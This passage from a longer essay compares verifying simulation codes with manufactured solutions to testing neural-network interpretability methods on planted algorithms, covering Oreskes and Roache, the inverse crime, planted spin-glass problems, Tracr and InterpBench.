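Roache does not object to tuning if the same values work reasonably widely. He thinks it deserves its slightly bad name if every new set of data requires new values.

### Models of open systems

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) goes further and argues that verifying or validating a numerical model of a natural system is impossible. It concerns models that governments used to make decisions, such as models of groundwater at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a nuclear waste repository. The US Department of Energy had defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

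They use "verify" in its ordinary sense of showing that something is true, and say this is possible only in a closed system, where the statement covers everything that could affect the outcome. For example, someone might sincerely promise to stay at home and write if it rains, but leave on a rainy day because their mother has died. The promise left out a circumstance that mattered. A groundwater model also leaves things out. Its cells may be metres or kilometres across, while scientists usually measure the rock's properties on a much smaller scale and at only some locations. Drilling enough holes to measure everything could change how water flows through the rock.

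A good match with data doesn't remove the difficulty, because several models can produce the same output, and two wrong assumptions may cancel without anyone noticing. Geologists' models share this problem with the XOR network that has 85 perfect circuits. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Successful predictions do make a model more probable, and Oreskes and her co-authors prefer to call this confirmation, which comes in degrees.

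Oreskes and colleagues also criticise a common way of testing tuned models. Modellers divide their data in two, tune the model on the first part and "verify" it on the second. The second comparison usually goes badly, so they adjust the model again, which makes the second part tuning data too. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They cite a review of five studies in which researchers later checked models' predictions and found that none had predicted the future accurately.

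Roache dismissed the paper as "worthless semantics and effete philosophizing". He said it showed no intuitive grasp of error tolerance, range of applicability or common sense, and that engineers use "verify" and "validate" as technical terms whose dictionary meanings don't matter.

Roache has a good case about the terminology. Oreskes and colleagues accept that the mathematical parts of a model may be verifiable, and they call comparison with exact solutions a critical step in developing a code. They object that a code is no longer verified when it is used outside the range of those solutions. But a tester can manufacture solutions for a much wider range of conditions than the textbook solutions cover. Roache also denies that a verified code guarantees the accuracy of a new calculation, so the two sides agree on this point more than his tone suggests.

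Defining validation as showing that a model is good enough for a stated use answers part of the remaining objection, because it drops the claim that the model is true. Oreskes and colleagues considered a definition of this kind and were not satisfied. They point out that a model can be adequate for showing compliance with a regulation while the regulation itself is inadequate. Roache's reply also doesn't solve the problem of rival models. An error tolerance can show that two models both fit, but not which one has the right mechanism. That may not matter to an engineer who only wants predictions under familiar conditions, but it does matter to a scientist who wants to know how the system works.

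### Are the two activities entangled in practice?

Winsberg objects that, in practice, scientists rarely have strong mathematical grounds for believing that the output of a complicated nonlinear model is close to the exact solution. The equations are seldom the "right" ones either, because modellers choose them partly for ease of computation. Scientists adjust the equations and the numerical method together until the combination works. In a passage that Jebeile and Ardourel quote, Winsberg concludes that "simulation results are sanctioned all at once", by theory, mathematics, physical intuition and data.

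The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Lenhard's study of the Arakawa operator as an example of equations chosen to cancel numerical errors. The operator puts one term of the atmospheric equations onto a grid so that the calculation conserves energy and remains stable over long periods. It is a weaker example than implicit large-eddy simulation because it approaches the original term as the grid becomes finer, so a tester can verify it in the usual way, whatever considerations led to its design.

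The philosopher Margaret Morrison thinks Winsberg exaggerates. According to Jebeile and Ardourel, she argues that past failures do not make numerical methods inherently unreliable, and that practitioners have developed techniques for specific errors, in a deliberate order, without assuming any is foolproof.

Claus Beisbart gives a more precise reply in a chapter of the 2019 volume that also contains Roache's account of manufactured solutions. According to Kadowaki, Beisbart argues that going back and forth during development is harmless, even if scientists revise a model twenty times after looking at data, provided that they can verify and validate the final version separately. Beisbart also says that Winsberg views the available mathematical methods too narrowly and has not addressed manufactured solutions.

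Kadowaki accepts the point about development but doubts that the mathematical methods are good enough. A galaxy simulation has to be accurate for many starting conditions, and nobody can check them all, so testers generalise from a sample. Manufactured solutions are mostly smooth, but galaxies contain shock waves, and galaxy simulations include rules that switch on and off abruptly. One extension of the method handles jumps, but only if the grid follows each jump and the tester knows in advance where it will be. This is hardly feasible for the tangled boundary between two mixing gases.

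Kadowaki also objects, correctly, that a manufactured solution solves an altered equation, so a small error on it does not guarantee a small error on the original. But Roache leaves the accuracy of each new calculation to solution verification. The objection about shocks and switches is more serious, because abrupt changes can also disrupt the regular convergence that solution verification depends on.

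Jebeile and Ardourel are hopeful about formal methods, which use logic to prove that software has a stated property. One such tool proved that the 132,000-line flight-control program of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors. Another checked a hurricane-flooding model's grid of more than a million elements for flaws such as two parts joined at only a single point. But a program can run without crashing and still give the wrong temperature. Kadowaki similarly objects that a well-formed grid doesn't show that the program solves its equations accurately on that grid. The two examples establish that some mathematical checks need no data, but not that such checks are enough.

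Kadowaki compared the published tests of six galaxy-formation programs, released between 2000 and 2015, to see what scientists do in practice. The tests for all six included a standard shock-tube problem, in which high-pressure gas bursts into low-pressure gas. Later programs generally had more published tests, and researchers had clearly added some of them after others found a particular kind of error. Few problems with full gravity have exact solutions, so for those tests researchers used more realistic scenarios and judged the results less strictly. Kadowaki argues that they were right to let physical and numerical evidence support each other.

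The survey is good evidence that astrophysicists do not follow the textbook procedure, but it cannot by itself show that they can safely ignore it. Kadowaki distinguishes the two claims. Separating verification from validation might be impossible in a very complex simulation but still necessary for trusting the results, in which case nobody would have good grounds to trust such simulations.

### Which parts of the distinction survive?

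In the encyclopedia entry, Winsberg calls the distinction useful in practice and warns only against treating it as a clean rule that real simulations are supposed to obey. In every example above, we can still ask whether the program does what its programmers intended and, separately, whether the result resembles the world. Code verification also still works in most of them, at least for the smooth parts of a program. A mistyped coefficient in a climate model is a mistake however the modellers represent clouds, and a manufactured solution can reveal it without weather data.

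The separation fails in solution verification when the equations that researchers want to solve depend on the grid. They can then validate only a particular combination of equations, numerical method, parameter values and grid. If they change the grid, they have in effect built a new model, which the earlier comparison with data does not validate.

*Computer modeling and simulation*, a reply to Winsberg, recommends that scientists leave a verified model unchanged during validation and simulate the same system with more than one model. The first precaution would have kept the engineer from hiding the missing eddies by adjusting the viscosity. If adjustment is unavoidable, as it often is in climate science, modellers can at least repeat the verification afterwards. The second precaution helps only if the models have different errors. Two channel programs that use upwind differencing on the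 same grid will have the same numerical viscosity of 0.0025, and their results will agree with each other and with the data.

Varying the conditions often reveals more. Oreskes and colleagues recommend testing a model in a wide range of circumstances, including some unlike those of its intended use. They were answering specialists who thought such tests wasted resources and worried that the results would lead people to reject models that were adequate for their purpose. In the channel, a test at twice the speed would have exposed the cancelling errors even if a finer grid was impractical, though the engineer would not yet know whether the equation or the program was at fault.

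## What changes when a method must infer the mechanism?

In the channel example, the engineer knew which equation the program was meant to solve because a programmer had written it into the code. The program only had to compute the solution. An interpretability method instead starts with a finished network and has to infer what algorithm the network runs.

Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and record every activation, so in a sense researchers already have a complete description, though it may consist of billions of numbers. They want a much shorter description that is still correct, and no equation determines which one that is.

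The table compares the parts of the two kinds of test.

| Testing a simulation code | Testing an interpretability method |
|---|---|
| Equation, which the code contains and which settles what counts as a right answer | A definition of a correct circuit or feature, which researchers dispute and which several answers may satisfy |
| Manufactured solution | Planted algorithm or planted features |
| Source term, which makes the chosen function an exact solution | Compiling or training, which makes the network run the chosen algorithm |
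| Grid refinement, with a predicted rate of improvement | No counterpart: more data or computation may help, but no theory predicts how fast the errors should shrink |
| Another flow that obeys the same equation | A naturally trained network, which may not work like any planted one |

Verifying a code gives a tester good reason to expect it to handle other flows, but recovering a planted algorithm gives much weaker reason to expect an interpretability method to work on a naturally trained network.

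### Why an artificial problem is enough for a simulation code

Pautz points out in *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that a code treats artificial problems the same way as real ones. The rest of the argument comes from numerical theory.

The heated-rod program's formula for the second derivative has an error of about Δx²/12 times the fourth derivative of the temperature, where Δx is the grid spacing. The Δx² factor comes from the formula, and only the fourth derivative depends on the temperature function. Halving the grid spacing from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the relative error from 0.083% to 0.021% if the temperature is eˣ, and from 2.07% to 0.52% if it is sin 5x. The errors for sin 5x are about 25 times larger, but both fall by a factor of about four.

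These small errors at each point must then lead to a similarly small error in the final answer. For linear equations, Lax's equivalence theorem guarantees that the answer converges to the exact solution if the formulas approach the true equation on finer grids and the program doesn't amplify errors as it steps forward in time. For nonlinear equations, testers have to rely more on the convergence rate they measure.

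A coding mistake usually makes the rate wrong, as the mistyped coefficients did in the Burgers equation. So if the rate is right for one smooth function that exercises every term, it should also be right for other smooth functions, including realistic ones.

No comparable theory covers interpretability methods. For example, a method might search for circuits using gradients, which measure the rate at which the network's output changes when an activation changes slightly. To estimate how much the output would change if an activation went from 0 to 5, the method multiplies the gradient at 0 by 5. This takes much less compute than running the network again for every component.

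Suppose the output is 0.4 times the activation. The gradient is 0.4, so the method predicts a change of 2, which is correct. Now suppose the output stays at zero until the activation reaches 3 and then rises one for one. The true change is again 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the method predicts no change and discards the component. The method's code is correct in both cases, but the method would pass a test that planted the first mechanism and fail one that planted the second.

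A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient at points between 0 and 5. In the second network, the gradient is 0 over the first three fifths of that range and 1 over the rest, so the average is 0.4 and the prediction is correct. But a planted test can't show which kind of mechanism trained networks contain, and a researcher needs to know that to judge whether the method that uses less computation is safe.

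### The inverse crime

Interpretability more closely resembles inverse problems, in which scientists work backwards from measurements to whatever produced them. In electrical impedance tomography, for example, they attach electrodes to a patient's chest, pass small currents through it, and use the resulting voltages to map the conductivity inside. The software uses a model to predict the voltages that any given map would produce, and typically adjusts the map until the predictions match the measurements.

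Developers usually test such software on simulated voltages first, because they then know the correct map. If they generate those voltages with the same model the software uses to interpret them, they commit what the mathematicians Colton and Kress called an "inverse crime".

Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, analyses a case simple enough to work by hand. Suppose that a quantity p really produces the measurement

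d = p + 0.5p²

but the software assumes that d = p. If p is 0.4, the measurement is 0.48, and the software returns 0.48, which is 20% too high. A tester who simulated the data with the software's own model would have supplied a measurement of 0.4, and the software would have returned exactly 0.4. The test would have hidden the entire error.

Someone who manufactures a solution uses one equation twice, first to derive the source term and then inside the program. This is acceptable because the tester only wants to know whether the program solves that equation. The same reuse is a problem when testing imaging software, which must infer what is inside a patient whose chest doesn't exactly follow the software's model.

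*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of electrical impedance tomography, accepts the same-model test as a natural first step because failing it helps developers diagnose problems in the program. It then recommends generating the voltages with an independent model, or at least with a much finer grid that isn't just a subdivision of the software's own. Adding random noise to each voltage isn't enough, because a moving patient disturbs many measurements together. The review also warns developers against adjusting the settings until the software reproduces an image they already know, and suggests blind trials to remove the temptation.

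Researchers still check for the problem. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trained a method for inferring an object's structure from scattered waves on data from an eighth-order solver, then tested it on data from fourth- and sixth-order solvers. The measurements differed by up to 10%. This is a fairly mild precaution, because changing the solver's order changes the numerical error but not the physics. If the equations left out some property of a real material, all three solvers would too.

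Sometimes a tester only wants to know which of several methods is best. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) concedes that its experiments arguably committed the inverse crime, since the same process degraded the images for both training and testing. But the experiments compared ways of scoring a network's errors during training, and the researchers expected the ranking to stay the same even if a different kind of blur made all the results worse. The ranking did stay the same when they varied the amount of blur.

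Tests of sparse autoencoders can involve the same overlap. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations as the same kind of sum, so the data satisfy the autoencoder's main assumption. A good score therefore can't support that assumption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a best-case scenario and acknowledge that some concepts in real networks may not be single directions.

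### Planting a solution in a spin glass

Physicists also plant answers in optimisation problems. A spin glass can be modelled as a collection of spins, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1). Couplings between pairs of spins favour either the same direction or opposite directions, and the total energy is

E = Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ and sⱼ are two coupled spins and Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between them. A negative coupling lowers the energy when the two spins agree, and a positive one lowers it when they differ. The task is to find an arrangement with the lowest possible energy. With 500 spins there are about 10¹⁵⁰ arrangements, far too many to check one by one.

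In *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions*, Hen, Job and colleagues (2015) compared the D-Wave Two, a quantum device with about 500 spins, with conventional algorithms. They needed hard problems with known answers, so they chose a random arrangement of spins as the answer and built each problem around it out of loops.

For example, suppose a loop of four spins has the planted arrangement +1, +1, −1, +1. The tester first sets each coupling to −sᵢsⱼ, which gives −1, +1, +1 and −1 around the loop. Each term in the energy is then −1, for a total of −4. Next, the tester reverses one coupling, say the last, so that its term becomes +1. This raises the energy of the planted arrangement to −2.

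No arrangement can do better. If we multiply the four terms together, every spin appears twice and cancels out, because its square is 1. This leaves the product of the couplings, which is now −1, so either one or three of the terms must be negative. The energy is +2 with one negative term and −2 with three. The loop is "frustrated", meaning that no arrangement can satisfy all its couplings.

The tester now adds up many such loops, which may share spins and couplings. With 100 four-spin loops, no arrangement can have an energy below −200, since none can get below −2 on any loop. The planted arrangement reaches −2 on every loop, so its total is −200 and it must be optimal. According to Hen and colleagues, recovering the separate loops is virtually impossible once the tester has added the couplings together, so a solver can't simply read off the answer.

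The recipe also determines how hard the problem is. Hen and colleagues varied the number of loops per spin, using loops of eight or more spins, and found that the problems were hardest at about 0.17 loops per spin, or roughly 85 loops for 500 spins. With far fewer loops, the loops rarely touch, so a solver can handle them one at a time. With far more, the reversed couplings are outnumbered. If 20 loops of length eight pass through the same coupling, on average 17.5 of them favour the planted arrangement and 2.5 oppose it, so most couplings favour the planted arrangement overall, which makes it easier to find.

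The apparent winner between the D-Wave and the conventional algorithms depended on the number of loops per spin, which the tester chose. On the hardest problems, the D-Wave's solution time grew faster with problem size than the conventional algorithms' did, which ruled out a quantum speedup there. At 0.4 loops per spin and above, Hen and colleagues could not rule one out, even against the best conventional algorithm. In the image-processing work, by contrast, the ranking stayed the same when the data changed.

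The D-Wave also set its couplings imprecisely. Many of the couplings in these problems were smaller than the device's specified control noise, so it sometimes found the correct solution to a different problem from the one it was given.

### When several explanations fit

In the four-spin loop, eight of the 16 possible arrangements have the lowest energy, −2. A solver that returns one of the seven that the tester didn't plant has still succeeded, because its task was to minimise the energy. In interpretability, however, if two circuits explain a network's outputs equally well but describe different algorithms, the researcher usually wants to know which one the network uses.

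An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out. Wirgin's example is locating a mirror from a reflected wave, which looks the same if the mirror moves by half a wavelength. Suppose the mirror is 37 cm away and the wavelength is 40 cm. Within the first metre, the measurement fits distances of 17, 37, 57, 77 and 97 cm equally well. Repeating the experiment with a wavelength of 70 cm leaves 2, 37 and 72 cm, and only 37 cm fits both measurements. Wirgin uses this example to defend the inverse crime, since a tester can discover the ambiguity and plan the second experiment using simulated data from the software's own model.

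In neural networks, the ambiguity can start with a single neuron. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1, or 2. A researcher who counts any activation above 0.5 as "on" will call the neuron an OR gate. With a threshold of 1.5, the same neuron is an AND gate. The rest of the circuit often doesn't rule out either reading.

Méloux and colleagues found the 85 perfect circuits in their XOR network by searching for circuits first and interpreting them afterwards. They also tried the reverse, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

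To test a proposed match, the researchers ran the network on one input, replaced the activations of the matched neurons with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This test is more demanding than comparing outputs because it checks the intermediate steps. Even so, with just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

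Larger networks had more rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they searched for circuits first, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, though they examined only its last few tiny layers. These results don't establish how many explanations fit a language model, but they do mean that anyone who assumes there is only one needs to justify that assumption.

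Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit solves the problem. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one answer, and they see little reason to dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, with a justification for whatever it leaves out. They also point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network's behaviour.

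A planted algorithm is guaranteed to be a correct explanation of the network, but it may not be the only one. If another explanation fits equally well, a method that returns it gets a bad score even though the evidence doesn't distinguish the two. A method that returns the planted algorithm may do so only because it is biased towards small circuits and the tester happened to plant one. Testers should therefore look for alternative explanations before scoring a method, which is feasible in networks as small as those Méloux and colleagues used.

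In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than they resemble those of the other network. A score near 1 means this comparison can't distinguish the networks, and a score near 0 means it almost always can.

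To test the score, researchers planted six algorithms for checking that a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list first, but 0.01 between those four and the two that count the numbers. In language models, the score separated the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. A researcher could use such a score to study a small network in place of a large one, but would still have to work out what algorithm the small one runs. The calibration also relies on planted networks, so it is open to the same doubts as any other planted test.

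### What can a tester conclude from a pass or a failure?

If a method recovers a planted algorithm, the tester knows that the software works on that network and that the method can find at least one mechanism of that kind. If it recovers different algorithms from many networks built in different ways, it is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one design. But the tester still doesn't know whether naturally trained networks have the properties the method needs.

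A pass also means less when the test shares more of the method's assumptions, but a failure means more. If imaging software can't recover a map from noiseless voltages that its own model generated, either the program has a fault or the voltages don't contain enough information to determine the map. Incorrect physics in the model can't be the cause, because the same model generated the voltages.

Some researchers make a broader claim about failures. Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis and argue that methods that can't find accurate circuits in its small networks "will not give faithful results" in the best language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly argue that sparse autoencoders that fail on their artificial data have little hope of working on real language models. On this view, passing an easy planted test is necessary but not sufficient for a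 method to be useful.

The argument works only if the planted network is at least as easy as a natural one in every respect that matters to the method. Planted networks are usually small and have only one task, which makes the argument attractive, but a small network can still have an obstacle that larger ones lack. In the gradient example above, the output stays at zero until the activation reaches 3, which defeats the simple method however few neurons surround it. If natural networks rarely behave like that, the failure is weak evidence about how the method would do on them. Gupta and colleagues report that their training process left very small gradients, which could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly.

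Testers also can't judge how hard a planted problem is by how simple its parts are. Hen and colleagues found that loops of four or six spins tend to produce significantly harder problems than longer loops, although a single loop of four is easy to solve by hand.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have a stronger case than most because their data satisfy the autoencoder's central assumption. But they had to choose how many features to plant, how much the features overlap, and how often they occur together, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the realistic values. They plant 16,384 features and recommend autoencoders with room for only 4,096, which makes an autoencoder more likely to blend several features into one. They argue that this is realistic because a language model probably has more features than any autoencoder trained on it can hold. That is plausible, but if their settings make the features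 harder to separate than in a real model, an autoencoder could fail the test and still be useful.

Mistakes in the test also affect simulation codes. Pautz at first put the source terms and boundary conditions onto the grid too crudely, which changed the observed order of accuracy even though the fault was in the inputs. He had a theoretical order to compare with, and the program matched it once he weighted the inputs correctly. An interpretability tester has no theoretical score to compare with, so they can easily mistake a similar flaw in a planted network for a weakness in the method.

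The tester can still look for such flaws. If a gradient-based method fails, the tester can train an ordinary network on the same task and compare the two networks' gradients. If the planted network's gradients are much smaller, the tester should rebuild it to avoid this and run the method again. If the gradients are similar, weak gradients don't explain the failure, which is then stronger evidence against the method.

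## How are networks with known algorithms built, and how realistic are they?

A tester can plant an algorithm in a transformer by writing the weights directly or by training the network under extra constraints. If the tester writes the weights, we know exactly what the network computes, but it looks nothing like a trained network. Training produces more realistic weights, but the tester then has to check that the network really uses the planted algorithm.

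### A programming language for transformers

The compiler Tracr turns programs written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021, into transformer weights. Each RASP instruction corresponds to something a transformer can do. An elementwise instruction changes each entry of a sequence separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate instruction moves information between positions, as an attention head does. "Select" marks which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions.

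This program works out, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second makes each position select itself and everything before it. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input "x a c x", it gives:

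| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selected positions | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

Tracr turns such a program into weights in six steps. It first represents the program as a graph of operations, then lists the values each operation can produce, which are finite in number because the vocabulary and maximum length are fixed. With sequences of up to three tokens, the fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Next, Tracr translates each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head. It assigns these to layers so that each one runs after those it depends on. It then gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other variable, and finally fills in the weight matrices.

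The network for this program has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions describe the input. Six of these represent the possible tokens (including two special markers), five represent the positions, and one always holds the value 1. The other two dimensions hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first attention layer does nothing, because a Tracr network has to start with an attention layer and this program doesn't need one there. The first MLP writes a 1 into the is_x dimension wherever the token is "x".

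A head in the second attention layer then computes the average. Attention weights can't be exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the head's scores by 100, which makes the weights on unselected positions negligible. At "c", the three selected positions each get a weight of almost exactly 1/3. The head writes (1 + 0 + 0)/3 into the frac_prevs dimension, and the last MLP does nothing.

Researchers can compile many other programs this way, including ones that sort numbers or check that brackets match. TracrBench, which Thurnherr and Scheurer released in 2024, contains 121 RASP programs, written partly by GPT-4. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a method that turns an explanation directly into weights, without RASP or a compiler.

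### What compiled weights leave out

Most of the weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero. Components that the program doesn't need are inactive, so a researcher could find much of the circuit by listing the nonzero weights. No two variables share a dimension, so there is no superposition, and anyone looking for the is_x feature can read it off a single coordinate.

A compiled network tests whether a method can follow information from one component to the next. It doesn't test whether the method can ignore active but irrelevant components or separate overlapping features, just as a manufactured solution that leaves a term at zero doesn't test the code for that term. RASP also restricts what testers can plant. Its heads either select a position or don't, and its programs output definite answers, whereas components in language models often make some tokens only slightly more or less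 likely.

*Tracr* describes an attempt to add superposition by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The researchers froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that compresses what each layer writes to the stream and expands what each layer reads from it. They trained it to reproduce the final output and the output of each layer. The program above still worked almost perfectly with 6 dimensions instead of 14. With 8 dimensions, is_x and frac_prevs mostly had their own dimensions, the irrelevant letters disappeared, and the position markers overlapped.

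The same procedure failed on a network that sorts numbers. The compressed version sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled network records where each number should go by setting one of several dimensions to 1, while the compressed network seems to record it as a quantity along a single direction. A method that correctly identified this new encoding would be marked wrong under the answer key. Gupta and colleagues point out that compression also leaves the inactive components inactive.

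*Tracr* recommends treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique", but acknowledges that a useful method might fail them because it relies on properties that only real networks have.

The planted programs may be more realistic than the weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reversed the process of compiling a program into weights. They rewrote small trained transformers as equivalent RASP programs, then used interventions to find a short part of each program that was enough to do the task. When a transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in training, they often recovered a simple program. This is good evidence that gradient descent can find algorithms of the kind that testers plant, at least on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, but it is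 little evidence about how a language model writes a paragraph.

### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, a benchmark that keeps the programs but sets the weights by gradient descent. They train a second transformer to match a reference Tracr network component by component.

This relies on interchange interventions. The tester replaces a component's activation on one input (the base) with its activation on another (the source), as in resampling ablation, but also predicts the new output.

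For example, suppose a network is meant to add three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 10, 20, 30. If a component holds the sum of the first two, swapping in its value from the source input changes it from 3 to 30, and the output should change from 6 to 33. If the component instead holds the sum of the last two, its new value is 50 and the output is 51. Without the swap, the two algorithms always give the same answer.

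Gupta and colleagues assign each head or MLP in the reference to a component in the same layer of the new network. Training then reduces three errors:

- The *behaviour loss* is the error in the network's ordinary output, with no swap.
- The *alignment loss* is the difference between the two networks' outputs after the same swap in matching components.
- The *strictness loss* is the error in the output after a swap in a component that matches nothing in the reference. Such a swap should have no effect.

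In 2022, Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training, which uses the first two losses. Gupta and colleagues added the third. They explain why using the example of a three-component network that should compute 3x + 2, where only one component belongs to the planted circuit.

Such a network could go wrong if, for example, component A computes 3x + 2, B computes x, C computes −x, and the network adds them. For x = 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. If the tester replaces A's value with its value for x = 5, the output becomes 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, which is also correct. The behaviour and alignment losses are therefore both zero. But if the tester replaces B's value instead, the output is 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, although B is supposed to be irrelevant. The strictness loss penalises this error, so training removes B's influence.

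### What the benchmark contains

InterpBench has 86 networks. Gupta and colleagues trained 85 of them on Tracr programs. They took 59 of these programs from TracrBench and generated the other 26 with GPT-4. The tasks include detecting spam keywords, removing repeated tokens, and checking whether numbers are prime. The last network does a simplified version of GPT-2 small's name-completion task, with the 26-head circuit reduced to three steps. It has 6 layers with 4 heads each and a 64-dimensional residual stream.

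InterpBench's networks are less varied than their number suggests. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, needed distinct circuits to train a neural network that finds circuits. They considered 84 of InterpBench's networks and dropped 48 because their circuits were the same as those of 8 others. Many of the programs apply one function to each token, such as squaring it or taking its cosine, and a single MLP can compute any of these. Averaging a method's scores over all 86 networks therefore counts a few easy circuits many times. Tan and colleagues also dropped one network because the released version was defective.

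The training doesn't always work. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 more TracrBench programs. One didn't compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their programs, which left 8. Gupta and colleagues had already used 59 programs from the same collection, so the remaining ones may have been unusually hard. But a benchmark built this way will tend to contain algorithms that are easy to train into a small transformer, and those may also be easier for interpretability methods to find.

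### Does the network really use the planted circuit?

Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until every swap in a validation set gave the right output. They then ablated the components outside each circuit, which should have no effect. The table shows the results for five of the networks. The middle columns give the largest share of outputs changed by ablating a single outside component, and the last column gives the accuracy when they replaced all the outside components with averages at once.

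| Task | Swapped | Averaged | Set to zero | Accuracy with all averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tokens that are "x" | 9% | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Fraction of opening tokens minus closing tokens | 0% | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0% | 0% | 7% | 83% |
| Detect spam keywords | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Abbreviate each token | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Swaps had almost no effect, which is reassuring but unsurprising, because the networks were trained on swaps. The networks also passed a more independent check, which was averaging single components. Networks trained without the strictness loss did much worse, and some of their outside components strongly affected the output.

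In about half of the 16 networks, setting a component outside the circuit to zero (zero ablation) changed some of the outputs. This can happen because the strictness loss doesn't stop such a component from adding a constant. Suppose the planted circuit in the earlier example supplies only 3x and an outside component always adds 2. Replacing that component's value with its value on another input, or with its average, leaves the output at 3x + 2, but setting it to zero changes the output to 3x. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Both points can be right, because the constant isn't part of the calculation that depends on the input, but a circuit without it gives wrong answers.

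The last column implies that some components outside these circuits have outputs that vary, either with the input or with the position in the sequence. Replacing a constant output with its average would do nothing, however many other components the researchers replaced at the same time. In the network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, an answer counts as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more, which makes the 0% look worse than it is. But even when Gupta and colleagues allowed errors of up to 0.25, which is large for a number between 0 and 1, accuracy was only 84%.

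Gupta and colleagues suggest that replacing many components at once pushes the network into unfamiliar states. Another possibility is that components outside the circuit compensate for each other, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Training could have missed this because the strictness loss swapped only one outside component at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) raised this concern in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* and changed the training so that each outside component had a 50% chance of being included in a swap. Gupta and colleagues adopted the change for the 69 networks they added later.

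Geng and colleagues, who were not part of the original team, tested ten of the larger InterpBench circuits by using resampling to ablate everything else. The circuits agreed with their full networks on 97.3% to 100% of answers to new prompts. This required keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, because the list of connections supplied with a circuit can leave out some that contribute. They also chose only circuits that passed this conversion, so the result may not apply to the rest. The supplied circuits therefore seem more reliable about which components matter than about which connections do. They also don't divide heads into parts, so they can't show whether a head matters because of where it attends or because of what it copies.

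The choice of ablation can matter even more here than in the year-completion task. For an InterpBench network that swaps neighbouring tokens, Geng and colleagues found that the less accurate circuit got the better faithfulness score in 1.2% of pairs with resampling and 70.1% with zero ablation.

### How lifelike are the trained networks?

Gupta and colleagues call their networks realistic and give two main pieces of evidence. Both come from comparing a planted network with an ordinary transformer of similar size trained on the same small task, not with a language model.

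One sign that InterpBench networks are realistic is that their weights have a similar spread to those of ordinary networks. For the task of computing the fraction of "x" tokens, InterpBench compares weight histograms using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence from the ordinary network was 6.87 for the Tracr network but only 0.16 for the InterpBench network. This shows that training has removed the most obvious oddity of compiled weights. But a histogram records only how many weights have each value, so shuffling all the weights in a trained network would destroy the algorithm without changing the histogram.

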